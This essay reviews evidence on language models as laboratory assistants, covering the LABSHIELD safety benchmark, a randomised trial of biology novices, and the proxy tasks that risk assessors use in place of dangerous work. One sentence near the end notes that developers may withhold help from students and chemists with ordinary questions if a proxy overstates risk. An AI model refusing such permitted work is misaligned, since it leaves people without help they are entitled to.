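A procedure can give the right product and still be unsafe to run. The aspirin recipe ends with a recrystallisation from hot ethanol, whose vapour catches fire easily. If a language model's version of the recipe had the student heat the ethanol over an open flame instead of in a hot-water bath, the student might still get a good yield of pure aspirin, and the run would count as a success in a bench trial that measured only isolated product. An experienced chemist would replace the flame, but a beginner might not notice anything wrong, so experts' results may not carry over to beginners.

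Software checks don't remove this problem. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, warns that models can write protocols that have valid syntax but are physically dangerous. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that errors are more serious when a model controls laboratory equipment than when it only writes text, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

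### Safety quizzes and safety plans

LabSafety Bench, an early benchmark, tests hazard awareness with 3,128 exam questions on laboratory safety, using text and pictures. Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) argue in *LABSHIELD* that a model can state the rules correctly on such tests and still fail to apply them at a real bench. They set up 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and recorded each one through a robot's cameras. The tasks follow US workplace safety rules and have four levels of danger. The model should carry on with a harmless task, check for problems if there is a minor risk, stop and alert a person if the risk is moderate, and refuse if it is high.

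Each model took two tests. The first had 1,439 multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, what could go wrong and what to do next. In the second, the model had to list the hazards it could see, name the kinds of danger they posed and write a plan. Suppose somebody asks the robot to switch on a hot plate next to an open bottle of ethanol. A multiple-choice question might be "Which object is a fire hazard?", which reveals that there is one, whereas in the second test the model has to notice the bottle without that hint.

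The safety score is the average of ten measures from the second test. One of them is the number of hazards that appear on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number that appear on at least one of the lists. If the model lists the ethanol and a cracked beaker, and the experts list the ethanol and the hot plate, the lists share one of three hazards, so this measure is 33%.

| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score | Plan, graded by an LLM judge | Plan matches the experts' (%) | High-risk tasks rated correctly (%) |
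|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 94.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 42.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 86.6 | 50.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 78.4 | 32.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 82.3 | 41.5 | 72.1 |

On average, the models scored 32 points lower on safety than on multiple choice. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because guessing earns marks on a multiple-choice test and matching a list exactly is hard. But the gap for people was less than 5 points, so the scoring can't explain all of the models' gap, unless the people already knew the categories in the answer key.

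Sun and colleagues call multiple-choice accuracy a poor predictor of safety. Their own results are a little kinder to it. Across the 26 models in the main results, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.58. It rises to about 0.7 without two models whose plans scored almost zero, probably because they did not answer in the required form. A quiz can therefore help to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is not much use for choosing among the strong ones. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical quiz scores and safety scores almost 10 points apart. The model with the best quiz score, o3, underestimated the danger in 46% of the high-risk tasks. (The percentages imply only about 70 such tasks, so the 95% Wilson interval for Gemini 3 Pro's 77% runs from 66% to 85%.)

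The LLM judge gave the models' plans much higher scores than they received when compared with the experts' plans. The comparison may have marked some sound alternatives wrong, as happens with written procedures. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the judge's leniency, which seems right because the two measures nearly agreed on the plans that people wrote.

In further tests with GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, safety performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the safety rules from the prompt, so a laboratory that uses a model for planning should probably give it the local rules each time. Nobody carried out the plans, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are better evidence that there is a gap between knowing rules and applying them than of its current size.

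### A randomised trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on inexperienced users comes from biology. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. To test whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial from June to August 2025 with partners including a METR researcher. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

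The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

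The researchers set five tasks and registered in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet plus models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Most routine core task, all participants | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
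| Same task, participants who attended nearly every session | 40 of 64 (63%) | 51 of 64 (80%) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated by pooling the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is too imprecise to show whether the models helped. It is compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

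The other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models finished the most routine task about six days sooner on average. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step is also counted at every earlier step in that task. The researchers chose the analysis that produced the pooled estimate of 1.42 after seeing how few people had finished.

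Within the group with access to the models, people who used them more were not significantly more successful at the routine task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show movements that text can only describe.

### Why beginners miss wrong answers

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a model's answer, discard a bad one and ask a better question, while beginners may not know that an answer is wrong or incomplete. A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), supports this. They examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the choice of the right materials and a suitable method for one of the core tasks, a step that required no manual skill.

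The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task, suggesting a 21% success rate for the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29, Wilson interval 26% to 59%). The models frequently gave incorrect advice, and many participants did not notice.

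Better advice might not have helped the others succeed, since people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, lack of manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than the trial first suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written prompts better. The trial mostly tested models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Its estimates are therefore probably too low for current models, but we don't know by how much.

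Studies outside the laboratory also show that the same advice can work better for experts. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people tried to help a robot recover from failures by following requests written by language models. Experts succeeded in 207 of 280 trials (74%) and novices in 161 of 280 (58%), although both groups worked from the same 24 requests. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) used eye tracking and found that experts kept more of their attention on their surroundings, while novices seemed to rely more on the model. Chemists who keep watching the reaction while they follow a model's instructions are more likely to notice when something is going wrong.

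No later randomised trial of beginners with 2026 models seems to be public as of early December 2026. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, internal studies by the UK government's AI Security Institute reached the more positive conclusion that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This does not contradict Active Site's result, because some novices in both of its groups succeeded too. The relevant measure is how many more novices succeed with a model than without one.

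### What carries over to chemistry

The trial's percentages do not apply directly to chemical synthesis. Its tasks took days or weeks and partly depended on keeping cells alive, whereas a student can make aspirin in an afternoon and see within minutes whether crystals have formed. Quick feedback makes it easier to recover from bad advice, so beginners might do better with simple preparations, but they might do worse with reactions that air or moisture can ruin, because the mistake is often invisible.

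The difficulty of recognising a wrong answer probably does carry over. A beginner who reads "0.5 mL of acetic anhydride" has no reason to suspect that it should be 5 mL, while a chemist would compare it with the amount of salicylic acid. Expert operators' success rates in earlier trials therefore probably overstate how well a beginner would do with the same text.

The trial also did not measure how safely participants worked. Its success criteria covered the quality of what they made, and all participants had safety training in a properly equipped laboratory. A chemistry version could use harmless targets such as aspirin, with a supervisor who steps in before anyone gets hurt and records each intervention. Those records would show whether a model makes beginners safer as well as more productive.

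### Why risk assessors use stand-ins

AI developers and government institutes also want to know whether a model could help someone do deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that testing this directly with beginners could breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that publishing the results could be harmful. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Relevant evidence may also be classified.

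Grading a model's written answers is cheaper still and requires no laboratory work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Its creators removed sensitive content before release. The survey notes that such a test measures recall but not whether a model can plan over many steps or use tools. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) combines public tests with private ones, some of which use deliberate stand-ins for harmful work. The tests cover knowledge and experimental design, which the report acknowledges are not the only abilities that could matter in practice.

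A written test can overstate or understate how much a model helps beginners at the bench. Suppose that 20% of beginners can write a sound aspirin procedure with the internet alone and 80% can with a model. A written test would show a fourfold improvement. But the 20% who need no help are probably the most capable. If 30% of them succeed at the bench, and 10% of the 60% who needed the model do, the overall success rate only doubles, from 6% to 12%.

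If the model also answers questions during the experiment, and half of the people with a sound procedure succeed, the success rate rises from 6% to 40%, almost sevenfold. In that case the written test understates the model's effect. A laboratory trial can also understate it if the models are old, the participants use them badly or the tasks are so hard that nearly everyone fails. All three may apply to the Active Site trial.

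In real results, too, models helped non-experts more with writing protocols than with laboratory work. Transformer reports that, in the AI Security Institute's tests, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult biology task as those with only the internet. Active Site's pooled estimate for laboratory work was 1.4 times, with an upper limit of 2.6. The tasks and models differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that protocols from models, which assessors first judged accurate in late 2024, have since proved feasible in a laboratory. That supports the assessors' grades, but a beginner may still be unable to carry out a feasible protocol.

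Developers may withhold help from students and chemists with ordinary questions if a proxy overstates the risk, or release a model with too few safeguards if it understates the risk.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing proxies before relying on them. Researchers would measure how similar harmless tasks are, then check whether results on one predict results on others. The paper suggests, as an example, that a proxy should pass if it explains more than 25% of the variation in new results. This is a low standard, because a proxy that explains exactly 25% reduces the typical prediction error by only 13% (1 − √0.75). Researchers would still have to extrapolate from the harmless tasks to the dangerous one.

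Estimating risk from a laboratory result requires further judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a future version of the Active Site trial in which models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Researchers could test the fivefold increase by running the trial again, but no experiment could test the estimated change in outbreak risk.
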